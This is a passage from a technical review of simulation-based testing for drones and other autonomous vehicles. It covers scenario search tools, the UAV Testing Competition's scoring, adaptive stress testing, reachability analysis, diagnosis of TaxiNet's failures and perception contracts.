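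For the first phase, the score is the difference between the simulated and the real path. Surrealist measures it with dynamic time warping, which pairs the points of the two paths in order, allowing for differences in speed, and adds up the distances between paired points. MazraehKhatiri tested this on one real flight past a 12-metre-long cargo container in an empty car park. In one experiment, the search began with a small box on one side of the flight path, and in a second, it began with a box on the other side. Each experiment had ten repetitions.

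The average path difference fell from 383.5 to 63.2 for the first starting box and from 116.1 to 59.1 for the second. Repeated runs of an identical simulation differ by about 58.5, so the match was nearly as good as the simulator allows. The largest gap between the two paths shrank from 6.9 metres to 1.1 metres in the first experiment. Each search needed around 70 scenarios, each simulated five times, and took about three hours.

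The ten repetitions did not all end with the same obstacle. Different boxes can force a drone onto the same path, so Surrealist recovers a scene that could have produced the flight, but it may differ from the actual scene. The test also covers only one flight past one simple object.

In the second phase, the search minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the drone's total distance to all obstacles at the point in its flight where that total is smallest, and the second is twice its closest approach to any single obstacle. The experiment began with a scenario in which the drone safely passed a building-sized block, with a second block too far away to affect the flight. The search moved the second block, taking on average 37 scenarios, each flown ten times, and about four hours. The closest approach fell from 3.36 metres to zero. Averaged over ten repetitions of the search, the final scenario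 led to a crash in 25% of its runs and to an approach closer than 1.5 metres in 84%. In the layouts that MazraehKhatiri shows, the drone hesitates between the blocks and takes a different path each time.

This second experiment started from a purely simulated scene, not from the rebuilt car-park flight. Each phase therefore worked on its own, but the experiments do not show that harder versions of a real flight are more realistic than scenes an engineer invents.

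A single run of such a scenario can easily pass, so repeated runs matter. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) uses a version of Surrealist whose search favours scenarios in which the drone comes close to an obstacle and also those in which repeated flights take different paths.

The robotics company ANYbotics later used the tool on a four-legged walking robot. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, report that adapting it took three months but only about 600 lines of new code. They generated tests against one experimental navigation program, which completed 40.3% of its missions. A newer program completed 71.2% on the same tests. That gap probably overstates the improvement, because the search had tailored the tests to the first program's weaknesses. The company's engineers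 then used the tool for six months on five of their own navigation programs. In a survey, eight of them said it found deficiencies that manual testing had missed, but the performance figures are confidential.

### The UAV Testing Competition

Comparing search methods is difficult when every team tests its own drone in its own simulator. Since 2024, the UAV Testing Competition has given all entrants the same task. They place box-shaped obstacles in a fixed 70-by-40-metre area so that a simulated drone flies dangerously close to one, defined as within 1.5 metres. The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to PX4 that uses a stereo camera to steer around obstacles. Its path planner is hand-written, not learned, so the results are more useful for comparing search methods than for understanding how neural networks fail.

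Each entrant may run a limited number of simulations per mission, 200 in 2024 and 100 since. The organisers then fly a selection of the submitted tests again several times. A run earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, 2 points within 1 metre and 1 point within 1.5 metres. The test's score is

10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

A four-minute flight that always passes within 0.25 metres of one of two boxes scores 10 × 5 / (4 × 4) = 3.1. With a third box, the same flight scores 1.4. The formula gives higher scores to simpler scenes, which are easier for engineers to understand.

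The scoring of diversity has changed every year. In 2024, a test suite lost points if its flight paths were too similar. The 2025 rules ranked suites separately on how little their obstacles overlapped, and that ranking counted for a quarter of the result. In 2026, obstacle diversity and flight-path diversity each counted for a quarter, and the danger score counted for half.

According to MazraehKhatiri, the first two editions attracted 11 new tools, with Surrealist as the baseline. The new tools included evolutionary searches, a generative network, a language model and *DeepHyperion-UAV*, which keeps the best test for each combination of chosen features so that the tests vary. No family of methods dominated. The overall winner in 2025 used mostly random sampling, combined with a good heuristic for placing the boxes.

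Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated the results of all three years for the three missions used every year, and added results for their own method, which had not competed. The figures below are for 2026, with danger scores totalled over the three missions and diversity figures averaged. At most 60 tests per tool were flown again.

| Tool | Confirmed dangerous tests | Danger score | Obstacle diversity | Path diversity | Weighted ranks (lower is better) |
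|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 | 47.7 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.50 |
| Symmetry-aware method | 58 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 2.2 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 | 16.9 | 10.4 | 25.8 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 | 20.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 9.75 |

TLQD came third of four, but its flights differed from one another far more than those of any other tool. An engineer looking for many different kinds of failure might well prefer its 21 dangerous tests to the symmetry-aware method's 58. Noise can also make a test's result unreliable. On one mission, Surrealist submitted 79 tests, and none of those that counted towards the score was dangerous on average when flown again.

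### Cheap approximations of the simulator

One simulated flight in the competition takes several minutes, so a tool has an advantage if it can discard harmless scenes without running the full simulation. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, did this with a simplified simulator, and their tool won the 2025 competition. The simulator runs the same path planner as the real software but replaces the flight controller and the physics with simple rules. The simulated drone moves in a straight line for a tenth of a second at up to 3 metres per second, more slowly if it has to turn sharply, and then the planner runs again. This is about ten times faster than the full simulation, which the tool runs only for scenes that look dangerous in the simplified one.

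The tool also exploits the planner's bias towards headings close to the direction of the goal. The first box is a thin wall set at an angle across the drone's route, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The drone goes around the shorter side because that path points more directly towards the goal. As it turns back to its route, it meets a second, longer wall at right angles to the first, which forces it through an S-shaped bend. Shrinah and Eder do not report how well this layout works without the fast simulator, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the win.

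The symmetry-aware method replaces the simulator with a small neural network that takes ten numbers describing two boxes and predicts how close the drone will come to them. Shrinah and colleagues trained and checked the network on 2,716 simulations of one mission, in which the drone flies in a straight line. To use it on another mission, they pick one leg of the route and rotate and shift the scene until that leg lies on the line from training. A pair of boxes should pose the same problem whether the drone is flying north or east, so the network needs no new training data.

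The program first generates 100 batches of random scenes and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance. It then goes through another 100 batches and swaps in scenes that make the set more varied, provided the network still predicts a clearance below 1.5 metres. Only the final set goes to the full simulator. Of the 900 scenes simulated this way, 375 (42%) were dangerous, compared with 265 (about 10%) of the 2,716 random training scenes.

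The 900 simulations do not include the training set. Counting both, 640 of 3,616 simulations (18%) found a dangerous scene. Training the network is therefore worthwhile only if the developer tests many missions with the same software. Changes to the drone's software may also make the network's predictions outdated.

The network's predictions were much less accurate on new missions. Its typical error was 0.50 metres on the training mission but 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on the three competition missions, where the drone crossed the obstacle area once, twice and three times respectively. The network accounts for only one crossing, while on the real route the drone may approach the same boxes again from another side. An error of 1.46 metres is nearly as large as the 1.5-metre limit, but 42% of the scenes chosen for that mission were dangerous. A filter can be useful without predicting distances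 accurately, as long as it ranks risky scenes above safe ones.

### Adaptive stress testing

The methods above fix a scenario before takeoff, but gusts, sensor noise and other aircraft can change the situation at every moment of a flight. Choosing a value for each second of a one-minute landing takes 60 parameters for the wind alone. Adaptive stress testing treats these disturbances as a sequence of moves in a game against the drone and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argue that probability matters because a search can nearly always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into any driver's lane at the last moment, and no software could prevent the crash.

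If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, *s*ₜ the state of the simulation and *p* the probability density of the disturbance, the method seeks to

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ being a failure.

Suppose the gusts in each second follow a normal distribution. The delivery drone crashes in two cases: after a single gust of four standard deviations, or after four gusts of 1.5 standard deviations each, with calm air otherwise. Each gust lowers the logarithm of the probability density by half the square of its size in standard deviations, so the total reduction is 8 for the first crash and 4 × 1.125 = 4.5 for the second. The second crash is about 33 times as likely, but a search for the lowest robustness score might return either.

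A reinforcement-learning program searches for such sequences by choosing the disturbances and learning from a reward. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's density, which penalises improbable gusts. It receives a bonus if the flight ends in failure. If the flight ends safely, it receives a penalty proportional to how far the drone was from failing. Once the program has found a failure, it tries only to make the sequence more probable, not to make the crash worse.

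Adaptive stress testing was first developed for aircraft collision avoidance. Lee and colleagues used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of other aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. The tests involved two and three aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) reports that they counted a failure when two aircraft passed within 100 feet (30 metres) vertically and 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally of each other.

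The team received ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state they could not read or set, so they let the search choose random seeds instead of disturbances. The search can return to any moment of a flight by replaying its seeds from the beginning. It arranges the lists of seeds as a tree. From the start of the flight, it repeatedly picks the seed with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for being rarely tried. When it reaches the end of a known branch, it adds a new seed and completes the flight at random. It then uses the total reward to update the averages along the branch. Two of the competition tools, *TUMB* and *PALM*, used the same kind of tree search to place boxes.

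A variant of the method runs two versions of the software side by side and searches for a likely sequence of events in which one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. It can also check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

Adaptive stress testing needs a simulator whose randomness the engineer can control and a realistic model of how probable each disturbance is. Such a model is hard to build. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but a real gust often lasts several seconds. Their model would treat a ten-second gust as a series of separate unlikely events, so the search would rank a failure caused by that gust far below failures that are less plausible in reality. The method also returns individual failure sequences and cannot prove that no others exist.

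### Working backwards from the crash

Reachability analysis can find every starting state from which the drone will fail. For the landing drone in the courtyard, the state consists of its height and its distance east of the pad's centre. Its rotors touch the wall at 0.3 metres east. An engineer lays a grid over all heights and distances, renders the camera image at each grid point, and records the command that the network and controller give there. A program marks the states in which the drone touches the wall. It then marks every state from which the recorded command leads into a marked state a moment later, and repeats this step until it has covered the whole length of the flight.

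Chakraborty and Bansal use a continuous version of this procedure. Let *l*(*s*) be the distance between state *s* and the unsafe region, negative inside it. For each starting state, they compute

*V*(*s*) = min over *t* of *l*(state at time *t* after starting from *s*)

*V*(*s*) is a robustness score for the flight that begins at state *s*, and a state fails if *V*(*s*) ≤ 0. Solving an equation that relates each state's value to those of its neighbours gives the values for all states at once.

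The backward method saves time by rendering only one image per grid point. Simulating a separate flight from each grid point would produce thousands of nearly identical images, because many flights pass through the same places. For the taxiing aircraft, with three state variables and 101 grid points per variable, the computation took 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating each starting point separately would have taken 67.5 days.

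The second example was a wheeled robot that steers through an office by camera. Its state has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The grid was much coarser than the first example's but still had about 24 million points. The computation took 6.5 days, six of them spent rendering images and running the network. The map showed that the robot often headed for gaps too narrow for it.

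Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. A basic model of a quadrotor has 12 variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. With 21 points per variable, the grid would have 7 × 10¹⁵ points, and rendering the images at the rate achieved for the wheeled robot would take about five million years. The method can therefore handle only simplified drone models, such as a model of a slow descent in which tilt and rotation hardly matter. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest replacing the grid with a neural network that learns the values from samples, but they have not tested this.

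The calculation also applies to only one environment at a time, so a new sun angle requires a new set of images. It assumes that the command depends only on the current state. If the network also uses memory of earlier images or its own last command, that memory would have to be added as state variables. Even with a fine grid, the result is approximate, because the calculation can miss failures that occur only between grid points.

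### Language models as scenario writers

All of these methods require someone to choose the parameters first. Language models can help with that choice by turning a vague aim, such as "test a search-and-rescue flight", into a description of the place, the weather and the mission. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* presents AutoSimTest, which divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One agent looks up similar cases among 205 reported drone incidents and writes a scenario. After a person approves the scenario, a second agent writes the mission file and a third writes the simulator's settings. Another agent analyses the flight log.

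The system produced 25 scenarios for five uses of drones, including parcel delivery and farming. All the mission and settings files passed automatic checks of their format and values. Two of the researchers rated every scenario as relevant and useful, but this is weak evidence because they developed the system. They also noticed that many scenarios had a "Similar Flavor", such as avoiding obstacles over flooded ground and avoiding them in smoke. Some scenarios included things that the simulator could not show, such as the movements of a drowning person. In a separate test, the log-reading agent identified all seven sensor faults that the researchers had inserted, one in each of seven logs.

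None of these results shows that the scenarios exposed failures an engineer would have missed. The language model had only 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may write better scenarios. The competition is a more direct measure. *TAIist*, a 2024 entry based on language models, submitted only 24 tests, but Shrinah and colleagues counted 19 of them as dangerous in their recalculation, the highest share among that year's entrants. Its total score was still the lowest, partly because it submitted so few tests.

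### What every search leaves out

As the example of the orange car showed, no search covers a parameter that nobody listed. In the competition's first two years, the tools could change only the boxes, so their thousands of simulations could not reveal how PX4-Avoidance copes with a gust, a thin cable or a moving crane. The organisers planned to add wind in 2026. Incident reports and language models can suggest further parameters, but the reports cover only failures that have already happened and been recorded.

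An optimiser also tends to return many copies of one failure, because once it has found a low score, the easiest way to find another is to change the scenario slightly. In the 2025 competition, *PALM* had 40 confirmed dangerous tests, more than any other entrant, but its obstacle layouts were among the least varied. Varied layouts do not solve the problem. In 2026, the symmetry-aware method had the most varied obstacles but some of the most similar flight paths, perhaps because its small boxes only nudged the drone off its route. A hundred counterexamples may therefore come from a single defect. Engineers first need to know which counterexamples share a cause. They can then group them by flight path, exclude the conditions they have already explored, or repair the defect and search again.

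## Tracing failures to their causes

A search returns a list of failed flights, each with its conditions and score. For the invented delivery drone, one entry might read "sun at 12 degrees, visibility 150 metres, wind 6 metres per second, score −0.3". An engineer cannot tell from this entry whether the sun, fog or wind caused the miss, or whether to repair the network or the controller. Banning flights in those exact conditions would not help, because conditions at the next sunrise will be slightly different.

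### Comparing failures with successes

The usual first step is to build a table with one row per flight, one column per scenario parameter and another for the score. The VERIFAI toolkit stores its counterexamples in such an "error table". Dreossi and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the ordered parameters, such as distance, to find the combinations along which the failures vary most. For unordered parameters, such as the colour of a car, the toolkit finds the values that recur most often.

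A table of failures alone can mislead. Suppose the delivery drone makes 1,000 simulated landings, with every condition drawn evenly from its full range, and 43 of them fail:

| Condition | Landings | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind above 5 metres per second | 500 | 22 | 4% |
| Wind of 5 metres per second or less | 500 | 21 | 4% |
| Sun below 20 degrees | 273 | 43 | 16% |
| Visibility below 200 metres | 158 | 43 | 27% |
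| Low sun and low visibility together | 43 | 43 | 100% |

Strong wind was not associated with failure, since it was present in half of the failures and half of the successful landings. The drone fails whenever low sun and fog coincide, but only the last row shows this. Considered separately, each looks like a moderate risk.

### Grouping similar failures

A long list of failures may mix several kinds, and averaging over all of them can hide the pattern in each kind. *Dynasto* (2026), a test generator for self-driving cars, first removes near-duplicates. It treats two failures as one if the distance between them is below a threshold, which its developers set using about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. It then groups failures by the events in each run, such as another car cutting in from the side, so two crashes in different weather can end up in the same group.

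For drones that have to find and stop at a target, *GRID-UAV* (2026) splits each flight at the moment the drone first comes within 15 metres of the target horizontally. A drone can crash, drift away or get stuck before that point, and can hover too high or stop in the wrong place after it. Better obstacle avoidance would not fix stopping in the wrong place, which happened in 16 to 17% of flights with all three versions of the software, even though one version reached the target in 69.4% of flights and another in 61.5%.

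*Reaching Is Not Finding* (2026) tests whether the same fix works for failures in a group. Among the programs that usually got near the target, 56 to 79% of failures ended with the target within the area visible from 50 metres above the drone's final position. Adding a new module for the last step of the flight corrected 50 to 62% of such failures for every program tested, including those that seldom got near. Because the programs navigate differently, this is good evidence that they share a weakness at the end of the flight. The result does not explain why the module failed to correct the remaining failures.

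### TaxiNet: from 4,000 runs to three suspects

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) took TaxiNet from the search for failures through to retraining. TaxiNet is Boeing's experimental software for taxiing aircraft, which Chakraborty and Bansal later analysed. Like the invented landing system, it combines a neural network that estimates position with a hand-written controller that steers, although it is not a drone system.

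Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without saying which images it had been trained on, so the team did not know where to expect gaps. The team used Scenic to vary the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. It had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Of about 4,000 random runs, only 55.2% met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely.

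With so few parameters, the team could plot the robustness score against each one. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning. The effect of clouds depended on the hour. At 8 am, the aircraft tracked the centreline much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky.

Performance was similar along the whole runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres from its start, where the median score fell to around −30 and the aircraft veered off the runway. The airport map showed that another runway crossed this one at about 1,450 metres. In the simulated images, the crossing obscured the centreline and the edge markings.

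### Switching off the shadows

Dim light easily explained the early-morning failures, and hidden markings explained the failure at the crossing. The poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain. The runway was bright and sharp at 2 pm, and brightness could not be the cause because TaxiNet did very well at noon.

When the team compared images from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. The table had no column for shadows, so statistical analysis of it could not have identified them, and someone had to look at the images.

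To test this idea, the team fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the series once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. The score fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the first series, but these fluctuations disappeared when the shadows were off. Because the two series differed only in the shadows, this is much stronger evidence than the plots. Simulators are well suited to such experiments because they can remove an aircraft's shadow without changing the sunlight, which is impossible with a real aircraft.

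Engineers can also change one factor in a single image. Chakraborty and Bansal found a run in which TaxiNet mistook a painted runway marking for the centreline and the aircraft left the runway. They examined the error by covering the marking with a patch in a copy of the image.

### Replacing a component with the truth

Engineers who know that shadows matter still have to find which part of the software to repair. A simulator holds the true position of everything in the scene, so they can disconnect the network, give the controller the true values and repeat the failed runs. If a run now succeeds, the failure depended on the network's errors. If it still fails, at least part of the fault lies elsewhere.

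Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with perfect ones and reran the counterexamples they had found, and the aircraft met its requirement every time. They concluded that the network's wrong estimates caused all of these failures. This rules out the controller as a cause only under the conditions tested. The team had deliberately chosen starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. Chakraborty and Bansal, using a different requirement, found starting positions from which the aircraft failed even with perfect estimates.

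The substitution can also put too much blame on one component. In the earlier landing example, a wind shift of 0.2 metres and an estimation error of 0.4 metres together exceeded the 0.5-metre limit. Given the pad's true position, the drone lands 0.2 metres off and passes, which suggests the network is at fault. But with a controller that cancelled the wind shift, the drone would land 0.4 metres off and also pass. Since either repair would work, the choice depends on cost and what else each would improve.

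*MoDitector* (2025) automates the method for self-driving cars, whose software it divides into perception, prediction of other vehicles' movements, planning and control. It searches for crashes in which only one of these modules made a notable error during the last half second, then repeats each run with that module's output corrected. The corrections prevented 89.2% of the crashes attributed to perception, 89.3% of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning and control. For planning and control, however, the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which prevents many crashes whatever their cause. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

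Many crashes did not fit the one-module pattern, typically because several modules had erred. When two older search methods tested the same driving software, this was true of 47 of 98 crashes from one and 190 of 265 from the other. These numbers depend on how large an error must be to count. A failure that involves several components may still need only a small repair. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, which found that failures often spanned several components even when the fix was confined to one file.

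Drone developers often replace several parts at once, so they learn less than they could about the effect of each change. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes simulated landings on a marker in AirSim. The first version of the system often lost sight of the marker during the descent and planned poor paths through clutter. The second had a new marker detector and path planner, and collided less often, though it still sometimes failed in changing light. Simulated landings that used the marker's true position instead of the detector's estimate would have shown how much of the improvement came from each part.

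### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

If the diagnosis of TaxiNet was right, better training images should remove the failures without any change to the controller. Fremont and colleagues drew new conditions from the same broad ranges as in their search, took one image under each, and trained new networks on sets the same size as the original. One set used random sampling, another used the evenly spread Halton samples, and a third included extra images from the areas where the network still did badly.

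| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random samples | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The network trained on evenly spread samples performed consistently all day and under every type of cloud, which supports the finding that the fault lay in the network. This result does not separate the effect of dim light from that of shadows, because the new images covered both.

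This network still failed at the crossing, so the team tried oversampling. They raised the share of images from the 400 metres around the crossing from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres of the runway from 20% to 35%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Hidden markings may explain this, since a single image with no visible centreline or edge contains little information about the aircraft's position, however many such images the network was trained on.

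Oversampling also left only 15% of the images for the remaining 60% of the runway, and the aircraft did worse there than with either of the other new sets. The overall figure of 86% does not show this loss.

Adding images to an existing set worked no better. The team took the network trained on random samples, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, enlarged its training set by 20% and trained it further. The success rate rose to 85% with more random images, fell to 73% with images of the crossing, and stayed at 82% with images from conditions that a cross-entropy search had identified as likely to cause failure. The search had correctly located the weak spots, placing about 95% of its samples between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, but the team could not tell from this how many images of each place to add.

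Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. They ran the process only once, and larger training sets or a different network might have lowered the rate further.

### Many parameters and combined causes

Plotting each parameter separately worked for TaxiNet because there were only six and some had large effects on their own. If an engineer divides each parameter's range into ten parts, 4,000 runs give 400 runs per part, but only 40 per combination for a pair of parameters and four for a set of three. At TaxiNet's original failure rate, four runs would all fail by chance about 4% of the time, so roughly 40 of the 1,000 combinations for a set of three would look like certain failures even if those parameters had no effect. With 20 parameters, there are 1,140 sets of three to check.

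One condition can also offset the effect of another. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that runway markings made TaxiNet fail, but that on some runways a similar image caused no failure at night, when lights along the centreline helped the network. An engineer who tested the markings on those runways only at night would have missed the failure.

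Changing one factor at a time is misleading when either of two factors is enough to cause the failure. If fog and glare can each hide the landing marker, the landing still fails when only one of them is removed, so neither appears to be a cause. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, but removing only 3 does not, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to reproduce it.

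They therefore ask separately which obstacles are enough to reproduce a failure, which helps generate more examples of it, and which ones an engineer must remove to prevent it. With 19 obstacles, there are over 500,000 possible sets to remove. Their algorithm removes random sets and ranks each obstacle by the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal changed the outcome. It then removes obstacles in that order until the crash disappears, and puts back any whose removal made no difference.

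The algorithm took between 110 and 2,305 simulated drives, depending on the track, to explain one crash with 19 obstacles. Testing the sets in order of size took 286 to 3,169 drives. If drone simulations lasted four minutes each and ran one after another, the algorithm would take between seven hours and more than six days per failure.

Yaacov and colleagues also assume that the same scene always gives the same result. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* and the drone competition showed that PX4 in Gazebo can give different results for the same scene. If a scenario fails in 60% of its runs, one success after the fog is removed is weak evidence that the fog caused the failures, because 40% of runs succeed even with the fog. Five successes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time if the fog made no difference.

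In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) build such repetition into delta debugging, a method that shortens a failing test by removing parts and checking whether it still fails. Their program repeats the shortened tests and compares the failures statistically with the original ones. They tried it on a wheeled robot in Gazebo and on software that assigns lifts to passengers. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they omitted stretches that added random variation. Shorter tests therefore also reduce the simulation time needed for the one-factor comparisons.

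### Automated diagnosis

The most developed recent work on drones looks for mistakes in hand-written code. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) use three language-model agents to test PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source flight-control program. One agent reads selected parts of the code and proposes a flaw, a second writes a simulated flight that should expose it, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour. The system found 105 previously unknown flaws, which people then confirmed. In one, the operator pauses a mission and the drone reports that it is holding its position but keeps flying towards the next waypoint.

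In the experiments, starting from a hypothesis also helped the third agent, mainly by reducing false alarms. On 50 flight logs, 25 of them with a flaw, it found 19 of the flaws and raised 3 false alarms when it had a hypothesis about which flaw to look for. Without one, it found 18 and raised 11 false alarms. GPT-5.4 found one known flaw in all three attempts when the researchers gave it the relevant code excerpts, but in none when they gave it the complete files. The system does not cover cameras or other hardware, so it could not have found TaxiNet's problem with shadows.

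Most of the automation for tracing failures in learned perception is less mature. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that spread from one stage of perception to the next. The method predicts the results of a set of reliability tests under each suspected fault, then uses the actual results to update each fault's probability. An active version also chooses robot movements that help distinguish the suspected faults.

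A plausible explanation of a failure can be mistaken for a diagnosis. In the AutoSimTest experiment with inserted sensor faults, *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* counts the airspeed sensor's fault as identified, although the agent reported problems with "controlling the airspeed", which is a symptom. *AutonomyLens* (2026), which proposes a test system for drones, warns that language models may rationalise failures that have several causes. Its design calls for follow-up flights under changed conditions. For example, if a drone loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, during a gust and with poor satellite reception, the system would generate new flights with stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of reception.

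## Mapping the safe conditions and estimating how often failures occur

Engineers who know why a drone failed still need to know in what other conditions it fails and how often failures will occur. A counterexample may show that the invented delivery drone misses its pad with the sun at 12 degrees and visibility of 150 metres. It does not show whether the drone also fails with the sun at 18 degrees, or how many of next year's deliveries will take place in such conditions. Engineers therefore need a boundary around the conditions in which the drone lands correctly, and a failure rate, which is the share of flights that fail.

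Neither the boundary of a drone's safe conditions nor its failure rate determines the other. Suppose two drones each fail in 4% of simulated landings. One fails only when low sun and fog coincide, and the other fails at random in any weather. An operator who grounds both drones in low sun and fog prevents all of the first drone's failures but hardly any of the second's. The first drone's boundary is the same at every site, but its failure rate depends on how often low sun and fog coincide there. If it always fails in those conditions, the rate is 0.2% where they occur in one landing in 500 and 2% where they occur in one in 50.

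Because repeated flights in the same conditions can end differently, engineers also have to choose the failure probability at which conditions stop counting as safe. A strict limit takes many flights to check. For each combination of sun, fog and wind, engineers need about 300 flights without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than 1% of the time.

### Perception contracts

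One way to find the boundary is to work out how much perception error the drone can tolerate, then look for the conditions in which its network stays within that limit. This limit is called a perception contract, and it can vary with the drone's true position. Conformance means the network's estimates stay within the limit in every position and condition the contract covers. Correctness means the drone meets its requirement whenever the estimates stay within the limit. A looser limit makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

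The delivery drone can illustrate this. Suppose it starts its descent up to 5 metres to one side of a pad on an open lawn, in still air, and that its controller again has *k* = 0.5 per second. In clear weather, the network's error never exceeds 0.1 metres plus a fifth of the true distance *x*. The worst case is an error that always makes the pad seem closer than it is:

d*x*/d*t* = −0.5(*x* − 0.1 − 0.2*x*) = −0.4*x* + 0.05

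After ten seconds, the drone is at most 0.21 metres from the centre, within the required 0.5 metres. In fog, the error might reach 0.3 metres plus two fifths of the distance, and the same calculation then puts the drone up to 0.72 metres from the centre. This wider error limit may describe the foggy images accurately, but it does not guarantee a safe landing. An engineer would have to exclude the thickest fog until the remaining errors are small enough.

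*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automates this process with an algorithm called DaRePC. The algorithm begins with a set of starting states, a range of environmental conditions and one nominal condition, such as clear daylight, in which the system works. It samples states and conditions, renders the camera images and records the perception software's estimates. A regression gives the typical estimate for each true state, which accounts for any steady bias. A second regression sets a radius around that value so that a chosen share of the samples, such as 91%, falls inside. For a 91% share, it penalises each metre that a sample falls outside the radius about ten times as heavily as each metre that a sample falls inside it.

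The algorithm then replaces the perception software with the contract and computes the reachable states, which are all the states the aircraft could get into if each estimate fell anywhere within the radius. It works forwards from takeoff or the start of the approach, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal worked backwards from the crash.

If all the reachable states meet the requirement throughout the flight, DaRePC returns the contract and the conditions it covers. If at some moment none of them meets it, DaRePC reports a counterexample. Often only some of them meet it, and DaRePC then splits the set of starting states in two, removes the environmental conditions in which the estimates were furthest from the truth, learns a new contract for the remaining conditions, and repeats the check.

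Li and colleagues prove that this loop always ends with one of the two answers, but the proof relies on several assumptions. One is that the contract approaches the software's actual estimates as the conditions narrow towards the nominal one. They checked this on 80,000 landing samples, and the contract became tighter after three rounds of narrowing and again after six.

### How many samples a contract needs

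No finite sample can show that the network always conforms, so DaRePC aims for a minimum share of conforming estimates. Let *p̂* be the share of *n* samples that conform and *p* the true share. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, states that with probability at least 1 − *δ*

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

For a gap of at most *ε* between the two shares, *n* must therefore be at least ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²). A gap of 1% with 99.9% confidence takes 6.91 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. A gap of 2% with 99% confidence takes 4.61 / 0.0008, or about 5,756. Li and colleagues used these two settings for their two case studies, and rounded the first up to 40,000. Halving the gap takes four times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more.

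The inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn. DaRePC applies it to the same samples it used to fit the contract, so the measured share is probably a little too high. The error may be small with thousands of samples and a simple curve, but checking the finished contract on fresh samples would be safer.

### A landing aircraft and a racing drone

The first case study concerns a simulated aircraft, not a drone, that approaches a runway at 10 metres per second from a height of about 120 metres. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. The environment has two parameters, the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

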